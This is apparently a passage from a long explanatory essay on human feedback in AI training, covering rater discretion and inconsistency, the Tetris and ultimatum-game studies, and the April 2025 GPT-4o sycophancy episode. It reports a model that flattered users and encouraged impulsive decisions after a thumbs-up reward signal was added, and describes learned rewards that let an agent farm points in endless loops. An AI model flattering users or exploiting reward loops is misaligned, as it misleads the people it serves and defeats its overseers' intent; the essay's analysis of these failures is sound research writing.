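These rewards are a badly wrong description of the game, since reaching the goal earns nothing. Yet a van that maximises them drives perfectly, because the best move in any position scores 0 and every other move scores less. It also learns faster than it would from the real points, because each reward already reflects where the move leads. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why RLHF has worked so well with a formula that describes people poorly.

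The risk comes from a constant that has no effect in the Bradley–Terry formula. If all the clips are equally long, the algorithm could add 1.5 to the reward for every move and fit the choices equally well. A move away from the goal would then earn −0.5 and the move back 1.5, so the van could gain 1 point per round trip forever. The same kind of positive reward cycle trapped the simulated dog, but there the cause was a trainer's overly generous praise. A large negative constant makes any quick ending attractive, including a crash.

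A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the trip has ended, when the reward is fixed at 0. In simulations, this moved the learned reward for the best moves closer to 0, though not all the way. A learner that maximised total reward and one that took the highest-rated move performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the loop with the highest reward predicted which would do better. A formula generated all the choices in these tests, so real trainers' mistakes could add other problems.

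Language-model developers have mostly avoided the issue because their reward models score single answers and training doesn't add up the scores over a conversation, so the calculation is the same whether a score means reward or advantage. The difference would matter if developers trained models on the total score over many turns. An arbitrary constant in the scores could then reward a chatbot for prolonging a conversation or for cutting it short.

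Raters may differ over what they are scoring. If a user asks a vague question about a symptom and one reply asks for more detail, a rater who judges only the help the reply itself gives will score it lower than a rater who considers where the conversation could lead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have tested whether rewording the question put to raters can change how they interpret it, but only with clips, not written replies.

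### How much the raters decide

With single answers, much of the vagueness comes from words such as "helpful" and "harmless". *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing alarm. A rater who puts accuracy first may prefer an answer that mentions diabetes and brain tumours, while one who puts avoiding alarm first may prefer the answer that recommends rest. Both are following the principles, and the researchers call this freedom *discretion*, by analogy with judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles.

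To measure discretion, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which of two answers better fitted each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech", or whether neither did. They called the result a *consensus* if some principles favoured one answer and none favoured the other, a *conflict* if principles favoured different answers, and *indifference* if no principle favoured either. They did this for the test portions of two public datasets of human choices about safety, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

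In the 15 to 20 per cent of pairs where principles conflicted, the raters' choices show which principles they put first. In Anthropic's data, the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty usually won, while helpfulness, obedience and free speech usually lost. That fits a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle won every time, so the raters weren't applying a strict order of priority.

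More surprisingly, raters often went against a consensus. They did so in 28.9 per cent of such cases in Anthropic's data, and in 14 to 20 per cent in the other dataset, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or both. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that seems too strong. By their definition, a single principle makes a consensus if the other 20 are indifferent, so some of these raters may have disagreed with just one of GPT-4o's judgements. They may also have cared about something that wasn't on the list. Other AI models went against the consensus too, DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 per cent of cases in Anthropic's data and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3 per cent. GPT-4o almost never did, because the consensus was based on its own judgements. The researchers acknowledge that relying on it as the judge is a serious limitation.

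Developers can't remove discretion just by writing more principles. An extra principle settles some cases that the others left open, but creates new conflicts elsewhere. Narrower principles conflict less often but leave more cases uncovered.

Reward models seem to learn the raters' priorities, whatever those are. The researchers trained two reward models on each dataset, and these ordered 14 to 21 per cent of pairs of principles differently from the raters, where a random order would differ on about half. The language models trained with those reward models differed on 44 to 71 per cent, and were no closer to the raters than before the training. This may reflect the test more than RLHF, because the researchers asked the models to compare answers instead of looking at what the models wrote. One of the two language models, Llama-3 8B, disagreed with the consensus in Anthropic's data about two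 thirds of the time even before the training, so it may just have been bad at comparing answers.

### Whose judgement a rater gives

A rater with discretion also needs to know on whose behalf she is using it. The philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). As an *extension* of the designers, a rater makes the choice they would make if they had time. As *evidence*, she helps them learn either a fact or what the public thinks. As an *authority*, she takes part in a decision on the public's behalf, and the designers should accept the result even if they disagree.

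Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a song that contains a slur. One answer quotes the word and the other leaves it out. Raters are told to "choose the less harmful answer", and they split 60 to 40.

| Rater's role | What the instruction asks | What the split means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Which answer would the company consider less harmful? | Some raters have misjudged the company, which can overrule them |
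| Evidence about a fact | Which answer would actually do less harm? | Some raters are wrong, probably the minority if most raters are competent |
| Evidence about public opinion | Which answer does the public consider less harmful? | The public is divided, and the developer should keep the 60–40 figure |
| Authority | Which answer should the system give? | The majority may have settled it, if majority rule is fair here |

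The roles also call for different quality checks. When raters act as an extension of the designers, it makes sense to compare their labels with the designers' own. Agreement between raters is a useful check in that role, and also when raters judge facts. But if raters are supposed to represent a divided public, high agreement would be a bad sign, and dropping the raters who disagree would remove the information the developer wanted.

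Actual instructions rarely say which role applies. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". In judging this, a contractor could reasonably apply company policy, her own judgement or community standards. Coyne thinks such instructions produce a mixture of all three, which may partly explain why raters agree so little. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment to test it and says the field needs studies of how instructions affect raters.

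OpenAI said in its paper that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, so its contractors' job was to apply those preferences. Yet it also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that it wanted their own judgment too. Anthropic's looser approach suits gathering crowdworkers' own judgment, but Anthropic discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, so its views could influence theirs.

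The authority role is the hardest to fill. Coyne argues that raters could speak for the public only if they were a random or representative sample of it and the company agreed to be bound by their choices. Contractors don't meet these conditions if the company selects them and can dismiss them for disagreeing with it. If the company presents their choices as the public's, it appears to have handed over responsibility that it still holds.

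### Ratings with no preference behind them

Whatever her role, a rater may have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data contains many of them.

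They place ratings on a spectrum by how much information each carries about what the rater values. A *non-attitude* carries none. A *constructed preference* carries some, but the rater forms it on the spot from whatever she happens to notice, so it may change when the wording does. A *genuine preference* is stable and carries the most. They add another category for measurement faults, as when a rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer.

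Their tests all measure consistency. A developer can repeat an item, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or check whether a rater's scores on related items fit together. If a rater changes her mind about an identical item, that suggests a non-attitude, while sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. None of the tests can catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean just "informative", because she has a genuine preference about a different question than the one asked.

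The researchers applied two of the tests to existing data. In PRISM, people from many countries rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, both on scales up to 100. The same person rated near-identical items at least 15 points apart in 20 per cent of the matching pairs in PRISM and 36 per cent in PluriHarms.

In PRISM, 44 of these cases involved the same prompt and the same answer from the same model. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement faults and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions can't be generalized to other ratings, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also relied on their own judgment of which exchanges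 anyone could have a view about. Even a polite reply to "thank you" might deserve different scores after a good conversation and a bad one.

The PluriHarms data shows the effect of wording. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs is a small sample to generalise from, but some of the differences are so large that they are hard to explain as ordinary imprecision.

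Less consistent raters also tended to be more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 per cent of requests. Unlike random errors, this leniency doesn't average out, so a developer who pools everyone's ratings may end up with a more permissive model than the consistent raters would have produced.

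The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily the right ones. Part of the link could come from the scale, since someone who rates every request between 90 and 100 can't give repeat ratings 15 points apart, however carelessly she rates. Lenient people use more of the scale and have more room to be inconsistent, so filtering might remove a point of view along with the noise. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is some evidence against this, since the filter doesn't seem to single out a recognisable group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

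### Disagreement that clear instructions would hide

Raters also disagree because they have different values, and sufficiently detailed instructions can hide this. In the song lyric example, the Bradley–Terry model turns a 60–40 split into a gap of 0.41 points between the two answers. If a new guideline tells raters that slurs are always harmful and 95 per cent choose accordingly, the gap becomes 2.9 points. The reward model will then treat a question that divides people as almost settled, even though the raters' own views haven't changed.

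How much this matters depends on the raters' role. If they were acting for the company, the guideline worked as intended, and the company should say that the 95 per cent is its own policy. If they were supposed to show what the public thinks, their ratings can't show that, because the guideline determined their answers.

However, an instruction can make the question clear without dictating the answer. "Would you personally be offended by this?" is more precise than "is this harmful?", and still leaves people free to differ. The remaining disagreement is more informative because it no longer comes from people answering different questions. Repeating some items later helps separate honest disagreement from answers given by people who have no settled opinion. If the 40 per cent give the same answer a month later, they are a real minority, and the developer has a reason to represent their view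 instead of averaging it out.

The repeat test is less fair to people who are torn. Someone who sees good reasons both for quoting the lyric and for leaving the word out may answer differently on different days, but her ambivalence is as real as anyone's conviction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such constructed preferences carry some information, and suggest improving the question or giving the ratings less weight. Dropping inconsistent raters would instead exclude her and leave the people who are most certain.

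Coyne would split the task among different judges. Experts would judge whether a drug dose is correct, a representative sample would judge what is offensive, the company would set the tone, and a body with public authority would decide how the model handles political controversies. Raters would know what each question was about and whose judgement it called for. The developer would still have to decide how much each judgement counts when an answer is accurate but offensive, which Coyne admits his proposal doesn't settle. The problem remains if raters make one overall choice, because each rater then sets the weights herself and the data doesn't record them.

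## Whether it helps to tell people that an AI learns from them

A rater can have a clear question and a clear role without knowing that an AI will learn from her answers. She can also know that it will learn but not how, like the people who trained the simulated dog with a real learning algorithm. Telling people that they are training an AI takes one sentence, while explaining the learning rule takes effort from both the designer and the trainer. Knowing that an AI will learn from them might make people more careful or make them act differently from how they normally would.

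### Teachers and critics

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox and colleagues tested the effect of knowing that an AI learns from one's feedback. They used TAMER, a learner that predicts a trainer's approval. Undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin watched a TAMER program play Tetris and rated its moves with two keys. Twenty-seven knew that the program was learning from their ratings. The other 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording of a program learning the game. This cover story was plausible because anyone watching such a recording would expect the play to improve.

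The researchers disagreed about what would happen. Their main prediction was that people who knew they were teaching would stop responding once the program seemed good enough, and its play would suffer. If so, designers might have to trick trainers into thinking they weren't teaching. The competing prediction was that teachers would pay more attention than critics and train better players.

Knox and colleagues counted how often people responded during each of nine stretches of 80 moves. After each stretch they froze a copy of what the program had learned, had it play 20 games and counted the lines it cleared. Teachers and critics didn't differ significantly on either measure.

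A non-significant result can mean that the experiment was too small, so the researchers also calculated a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured "no difference" by 4.67 to 1 for the frequency of feedback and by 4.28 to 1 for the program's final performance. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be a little over 80 per cent confident that the role made no difference.

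The experiment is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. Knox and colleagues used a standard calculation which assumes that a real difference, if there is one, has an even chance of exceeding one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for a cover story. A simple comparison of groups this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, but only about a 25 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

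Knox and colleagues allow that the result could mean either that the trainer's role had little effect on her feedback or that TAMER learned well despite the effect. Counting presses can't show which is right, because two people can press equally often and reward different moves. TAMER could plausibly tolerate some differences in feedback, since it only needs to rank the moves correctly. The critic's role may also suit TAMER unusually well. Someone who thinks she is watching a recording has no reason to encourage the player or hint at its next move, so she can only judge the move she has just seen, which is the kind of feedback TAMER is designed to use. A learner that added up its rewards might have given a different result.

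Either way, the researchers found no advantage in deceiving people, which they call "an ethically questionable trade-off" even when it improves performance.

### A program that plays badly when its trainer goes quiet

Since telling people that they were teaching hadn't changed how often they responded, Knox and colleagues next tried to change it through the program's behaviour. Everyone in this second experiment knew that they were training the program. For 19 people, it always made the move it rated highest. For another 30, it deliberately chose worse moves when they responded less. It tracked their responses with two running totals, updated after every move:

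a = 0.2 × old a + 1 if the trainer responded (+ 0 if she didn't)

b = 0.2 × old b + 1

frequency = a / b

Because of the 0.2, earlier responses soon count for little. If a trainer who has responded to every move misses one, her frequency falls from 1 to 0.2, and a response to the next move brings it back to 0.84. At low frequencies, the program was more likely to pick a mediocre move or the one it rated worst.

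A final group of 30 controlled for the effect of bad play in general. Their programs also misbehaved, but followed the recorded responses of a trainer in the previous group, so the participants could not stop the misbehavior.

Across all the trainers, the frequency of feedback didn't differ significantly between the groups. The programs that always made their best move learned to play better than either kind that made deliberate mistakes (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). But many programs never learned to play. In the ninth test, 23 of 79 cleared one line or none, while 47 cleared more than 100. Deliberate mistakes hardly stand out in a program that always plays badly, so the researchers removed unsuccessful trainers and anyone matched to them, then repeated the analysis with the remaining 36. Among these, people whose programs reacted to their silence gave feedback most often, though the difference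 from ordinary training was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The paper concludes that the technique increases feedback, which is too confident for groups of 10 and 16 that the researchers selected after seeing how the training went.

The extra feedback didn't improve the programs' play either. Knox and colleagues suspect that it mostly taught the programs to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which is little help in picking the best move. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback. To separate these explanations, the researchers propose keeping the same moves but replacing everyone's ratings with those of one fixed formula. If the programs still learned badly, the choice of moves would be the cause.

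A small change in the instructions may have had a clearer effect than either manipulation. The instructions in the first experiment began "If it has made a good move, press", with a matching line for bad moves. Because people had responded so often, Knox and colleagues changed this to "If you feel it is necessary to reward it, press", again with a line for punishment. People training the ordinary program then responded less than the teachers in the first experiment had, although the algorithm was the same and both groups knew that they were teaching. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the researchers didn't assign people to the two wordings at random and other parts of the instructions also differed. But the effect is plausible, since trainers given the new wording could decide whether a move needed a response instead of having to judge every one.

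### Turning down money to teach fairness

In a different kind of task, people who know they are training an AI do change their behaviour. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who only wanted money would accept any amount above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total.

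In the first experiment, 213 people each played 24 rounds as the responder. Half the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from another person, and each offered the participant between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 saw neither and were told nothing about training.

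People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers (p = 0.01) but treated fair offers the same as everyone else. Judging from the reported test statistics, the groups' acceptance rates for unfair offers differed by about a third of a standard deviation. Whether the proposal came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

Participants may have rejected unfair offers because they thought it "worth it to give up a little bit of money now" for better offers later, according to Kool, quoted by TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group (p < 0.001). The differences from the control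 group were roughly 0.6 to 0.7 of a standard deviation, larger than in the first experiment. Both training groups also accepted slightly fewer fair offers, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4. According to TRIADS, the results were similar when participants believed that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

Participants gave up only cents to reject unfair offers. Their bonus in the 2023 experiments was 5 per cent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, rejecting all 12 unfair offers lowered the expected bonus by 5 cents. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) nevertheless describes people giving up "a few bucks". Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might stop paying for fairness at higher stakes, as they do in the ordinary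 ultimatum game.

The experiments also can't separate the effect of training an AI from the effect of the webcam picture. Only the training groups saw the picture, and people may behave more fairly when something reminds them of being watched.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to Washington University in St. Louis. People who were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the AI. When the researchers invited people back and told them their choices would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI the first time still did so. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. People might also have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or decided they liked the stricter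 rule. Whatever the reason, a designer can't recover someone's normal behaviour just by announcing that training is over.

### Intuition or calculation

Later experiments could show whether people were working out the consequences of their choices. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI learned to respond to proposals. In the follow-up session, the proposals would come from either the participant or other participants.

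This reverses the incentive. Suppose someone offers the participant $2. If she accepts, she gets $2 now and helps train the AI to accept $2, so she can later offer it $2 and keep $8. If she rejects, she gives up the $2 and teaches the AI to reject her own low offers. A participant who only wanted money would therefore accept every offer. Across three experiments, people training the AI still rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that the participants relied on intuition.

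That is stronger evidence against careful pursuit of money than against careful thought. Someone who believes that an AI should refuse unfair offers could think it through and still reject the $2. She could also have thought about the consequences but wrongly assumed that any AI trained on her rejections would become more generous. The researchers hadn't asked about people's motives in the 2024 work. Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and might simply have been following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

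The 2023 participants would have had trouble working out the consequences even if they had tried, because the researchers didn't tell them how the AI would learn. Treiman and colleagues point out that the AI could have been learning to maximise its own earnings, to minimise the participant's or to make fair offers. To see how much this matters, suppose an AI can offer either $2 or $5, and the participant always accepts $5.

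| What the AI tries to do | What it learns when she rejects $2 more often |
|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible as the proposer | Offer $5, once she rejects more than 37.5 per cent of the $2 offers |
| Leave her with as little as possible | Keep offering $2, because a rejection leaves her with nothing |
| Copy her as a responder | Reject $2 |

The figure of 37.5 per cent comes from comparing the AI's earnings. An offer of $5 leaves it $5 for certain, while an offer of $2 leaves it $8 if she accepts, so the lower offer earns it more on average only if she rejects it less than 37.5 per cent of the time. Her rejections would teach fairness to an AI that maximised its own earnings, but would teach unfairness to one that minimised hers. If she knows only that she is training an AI, she has a reason to change her behaviour but can't tell which change would help. Treiman and colleagues expect that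 people who knew the AI's goal would adapt to it, and would punish an AI more if it maximised its own earnings, but they left that to future research.

### A notice that most people skip

Online services mostly tell people about AI training in consent notices, which are much easier to ignore than a reminder on every round. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested such notices in the same game. Some participants could decide whether to let their choices train an AI, and some could open a description of how the data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the description. Those who agreed without reading it played like people who didn't know about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed notice had about the same effect as a brief one, and people spent about as long reading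 it.

This qualifies the earlier finding, because agreeing to train an AI wasn't enough to change anyone's behaviour. But people chose whether to read the description, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness or AI. To isolate the effect of reading it, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to read it and check that they understood it.

### Judging a move and acting for oneself

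The Tetris and ultimatum results seem to conflict because the participants were doing different things. A Tetris trainer presses a key only to rate a move. A badly placed piece is just as bad in a recording as in a live game, and she gives up nothing by pressing the key, so being told that the program learns from her ratings gives her little reason to change them.

If a responder in the ultimatum game hasn't been told about any training, accepting $2 just means taking the money. If she knows an AI will learn from her choice, accepting also teaches it that $2 is an acceptable offer. She may be happy to take the $2 but not want to teach the AI that, so telling her about the training gives her choice a second purpose that conflicts with the first.

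The studies also differ in what people were judging. Everyone agrees that the point of Tetris is to clear lines, whereas fairness is a moral matter on which people may want to influence an AI. With 57 participants, Knox and colleagues would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in the first ultimatum experiment. An equal number of key presses also doesn't show that the verdicts were the same.

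A more direct comparison would be to have people rate an AI's proposals as fair or unfair, with no money to accept or reject, and to tell half of them that their ratings will train the AI. If both halves gave the same ratings, that would support the idea that awareness changes how people act more than how they judge. If the ratings differed, the moral subject would be the more likely explanation.

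### What people do, or what they want the AI to do

Treiman and colleagues describe the change in behaviour as a problem for developers, because an algorithm trained on these choices learns a distorted version of how people normally behave. Whether that is a problem depends on what the developer is building.

Suppose that people who know nothing about training accept 70 per cent of $2 offers, and people who know that they are training an AI accept 55 per cent. (These figures are invented, but the direction of the difference matches the experiments.) An AI that maximises its earnings would expect $5.60 from offering $2 to the uninformed group, so it would make low offers. It would expect only $4.40 from offering $2 to the informed group, so it would offer $5 instead. The informed group's data is wrong for a designer who wants to predict how ordinary people bargain, and an AI trained on it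 would overpay. But that data is better for a designer who wants an AI that treats people as they think it should, because it reflects a wish that can't be seen in their ordinary choices.

The same question arises with video recommendations. What someone watches late at night is good evidence of what she will watch tomorrow night, but it may be a poor guide to what she would like the system to recommend.

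Mixing the two kinds of data can hide the difference. If a fifth of the people read the notice and accept 55 per cent of $2 offers while the rest accept 70 per cent, the combined rate is 67 per cent, and the AI keeps offering $2. The people who rejected offers to teach it fairness have then lost money without changing what it offers. A developer could avoid this by recording what each person knew when choosing, and Treiman and colleagues likewise recommend documenting and accounting for such shifts.

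People who know that an AI learns from them don't all want to teach it the same thing, either. An even split is an obvious standard of fairness in the ultimatum game, but Treiman and colleagues note that people disagree about who should get a donated kidney. Some give priority to time on the waiting list and others to age or urgency, and each could train an AI towards their own idea of fairness. Some people have worse aims. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and users who knew this deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

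### Workers who don't know what their ratings are for

One of GlobalLogic's raters told the *Guardian* that the raters didn't know what their work was for. The people who thought they were critiquing a Tetris recording didn't know their purpose either, and the program learned just as well from them. But they knew what counted as a good move. Workers can manage without knowing the purpose of their work as long as that purpose wouldn't change the right answer.

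It would often help. Suppose a company asks a worker to choose the better summary of a medical record. A doctor might need the exact doses and test results, while a patient might need an explanation of what they mean. If the worker doesn't know who the summary is for, she has to guess, and different workers will guess differently. Their choices will look inconsistent, as if the rating criteria were unclear, even though each worker may be applying a sensible standard.

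The purpose of the data can even reverse what a worker should do. A worker asked to write convincing false news should make it as persuasive as she can if the company is building a detector, but she may want to refuse if the company plans to train a chatbot to imitate her writing. A company that withholds the purpose also stops her from making that decision, even if the data turns out to be good.

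### When a thumbs-up became a reward

Chatbot users also train AI systems, often while doing something else. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

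OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The effect of each signal depends on its weight. In a hypothetical example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the predicted ratings make up a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. Raising their share to two fifths puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68, though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. OpenAI says the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

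The thumbs data was one of several possible causes. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI considered the thumbs signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

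Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but a small trial with real users had gone well, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial relied on some of the same approval that was now helping to train the model. After the release, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

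A user who presses thumbs-up after an answer about a quarrel with her sister may mean that the advice was good, that she felt better, or just "thanks". In each case, training pushes the model toward similar answers, for other people as well as for her. OpenAI's account doesn't cover what users believed the buttons did, so the episode doesn't prove that a misunderstanding caused the sycophancy. A user who knew how OpenAI would use her click might still have pressed thumbs-up because she liked the answer.

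The experiments give some reason to think awareness could help. Clicking thumbs-up, like pressing a key in Tetris, requires no sacrifice, but it can also be a personal reaction to a conversation. A user might hesitate to reward flattery if she thought of the click as advice on how to treat strangers. People in the ultimatum game held an AI to a higher standard even when only other people would encounter it. But they saw a reminder on every round. A sentence in ChatGPT's terms of use would probably have no more effect than the descriptions that most of Treiman and colleagues' participants never opened.

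## Training the trainer and wording the question

A developer could tell people how an AI uses their answers, not just that it learns from them, or could word the question so that their ordinary answers suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried both with the delivery-van game. Other researchers had already tried explaining recommender systems and robots to their users, with mixed results.

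### Earlier attempts

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people an internet radio station called AuPair to use for five days. Listeners could rate a song, say it was too mellow, or tell the program to prefer or avoid music that matched certain words. Everyone got a 15-minute lesson on these controls. Thirty people also got a 15-minute lesson on how the program chose songs, including how it used words written about artists to decide which artists were similar. Someone who understood this could work out that a rare word like "Merseybeat" would steer the station better than a common one like "oldies".

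People who had the extra lesson did better on a test of which action would achieve a given goal, and they were still ahead five days later. But they weren't significantly more satisfied with the music (p = 0.13), and a higher final test score didn't predict satisfaction either (p = 0.27). People whose scores improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but improvement explained only 7 per cent of the variation in their answers. This is also only a correlation, and good results may have helped people understand the program.

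After five days of using the program, the people without the extra lesson didn't understand it any better, but they thought they did. Their average confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, the same level as the people who had been taught. A developer therefore can't find out which trainers need an explanation by asking them whether they understand.

In *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, Cakmak and Takayama left 30 people alone with a two-armed robot called PR2. The participants had to program it to move a pill bottle and fold a towel by guiding its arms and giving spoken commands. All of them had a one-page manual. Ten also had a written tutorial, and another ten had a video of someone following the same steps, which lasted less than four minutes.

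The video helped most. All ten people who had it succeeded at the first two tasks, and nine succeeded at each of the others. Among those with only the manual, between seven and nine succeeded at each task. Eight people with only the manual called for help, compared with one with the video. Only two people finished the written tutorial. Its steps depended on the robot recognizing every command, so when the robot misrecognized one, people often carried on with steps that no longer made sense.

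The video's effect on speed didn't last. It cut the average time for the first task from about 12 minutes to 4, but people with only the manual were faster at the third task, probably because they had learned more by trial and error. Over all four tasks, the video group spent about six minutes less on programming, but the difference wasn't significant, and they had spent nearly six minutes watching the video.

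Both studies explained a system to people and left them to work out how best to use it. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, instead gave people instructions on how to teach, called *teaching guidance*. Some of these instructions came from algorithms that find the smallest set of examples from which a program can learn a rule.

Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms are poisonous from five yes-or-no features. A mushroom is poisonous if it has both a red cap and white spots, but the program knows only that the rule is a list of required features. A good teacher first shows it a poisonous mushroom, then another poisonous one that differs in the other three features, which proves that those features don't matter. She then shows a harmless mushroom that lacks only the spots and another that lacks only the red cap, which proves that both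 are required. The program can learn the rule from just these four of the 32 possible mushrooms.

Across four online experiments, people often didn't find efficient sequences like this on their own. Step-by-step guidance substantially improved their teaching, and so did simpler advice to show borderline cases. This is encouraging because the trainers didn't need to understand the program. But they were choosing examples of a rule the researchers had given them, and each example had a correct label. Trainers in RLHF usually judge behaviour someone else has selected, often with no correct answer to check against.

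### Teaching people the algorithm's assumption

In RLHF, the assumption to explain to trainers is the preference model, which describes how people choose between clips. Most algorithms assume that people compare *partial return*, the points collected within each clip. But people's choices usually fit better with *regret*, a measure of how far the van's moves fell short of the best ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could influence people to choose by either measure.

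In every experiment, participants first learned what each object in the game was worth and practised driving. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a group and asked them to compare pairs of clips. They measured whether people's choices moved towards the intended reading and whether an algorithm that assumed this reading learned a better reward from those choices. For the second measure, they divided the choices into batches, learned a reward function from each, and counted how many of the functions led to near-perfect driving.

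The percentages in the table are the share of choices that matched those of someone following the reading without mistakes. "Clearly" means that the change in choices was statistically significant on cross-entropy loss, the researchers' main measure.

| What people were given | Intended reading | Matching choices, without and with it | Did choices move? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
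| The number on screen | Partial return | 49% → 75% | Clearly | Yes |
| The number on screen | Regret | 56% → 76% | Clearly | Yes |
| Lessons, same game | Partial return | 54% → 76% | Clearly | No, it got worse |
| Lessons, same game | Regret | 69% → 75% | Clearly | Yes |
| Lessons, then a new game | Partial return | 60% → 86% | Clearly | Yes |
| Lessons, then a new game | Regret | 73% → 73% | No | Yes |
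| A different question | Partial return | 55% → 65% | Clearly | Yes |
| A different question | Regret | 70% → 69% | Not clearly | Yes |
| A different question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 68% → 69% | Not clearly | Yes |
| A different question, with tunnels | Regret | 66% → 61% | Not clearly | Only with larger batches |

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the number, but it had a large effect on people's choices. This shows that those choices are easy to influence. Developers couldn't use this method, though, because calculating the number requires the true reward, which is what RLHF is supposed to find out.

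In the second experiment, people learned to work out the number themselves, with ten people in each group. The lessons called partial return the "score so far" and replaced regret with the "biggest possible final score", which ranks two clips the same way as regret does if they start in the same place and nothing depends on luck. People calculated these scores for a few clips and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. They also learned what to ignore. For example, the partial-return group was not supposed to consider how well the van was likely to do later.

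Each taught group's choices moved towards the reading it had learned. The choices of people taught partial return also fitted regret less well than those of people who had no lessons. A better understanding of the game's points alone wouldn't explain this, because it should have made their choices fit both readings better. But the researchers also changed the question. They asked the taught groups which path had the highest score of the kind they had learned, while the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the question.

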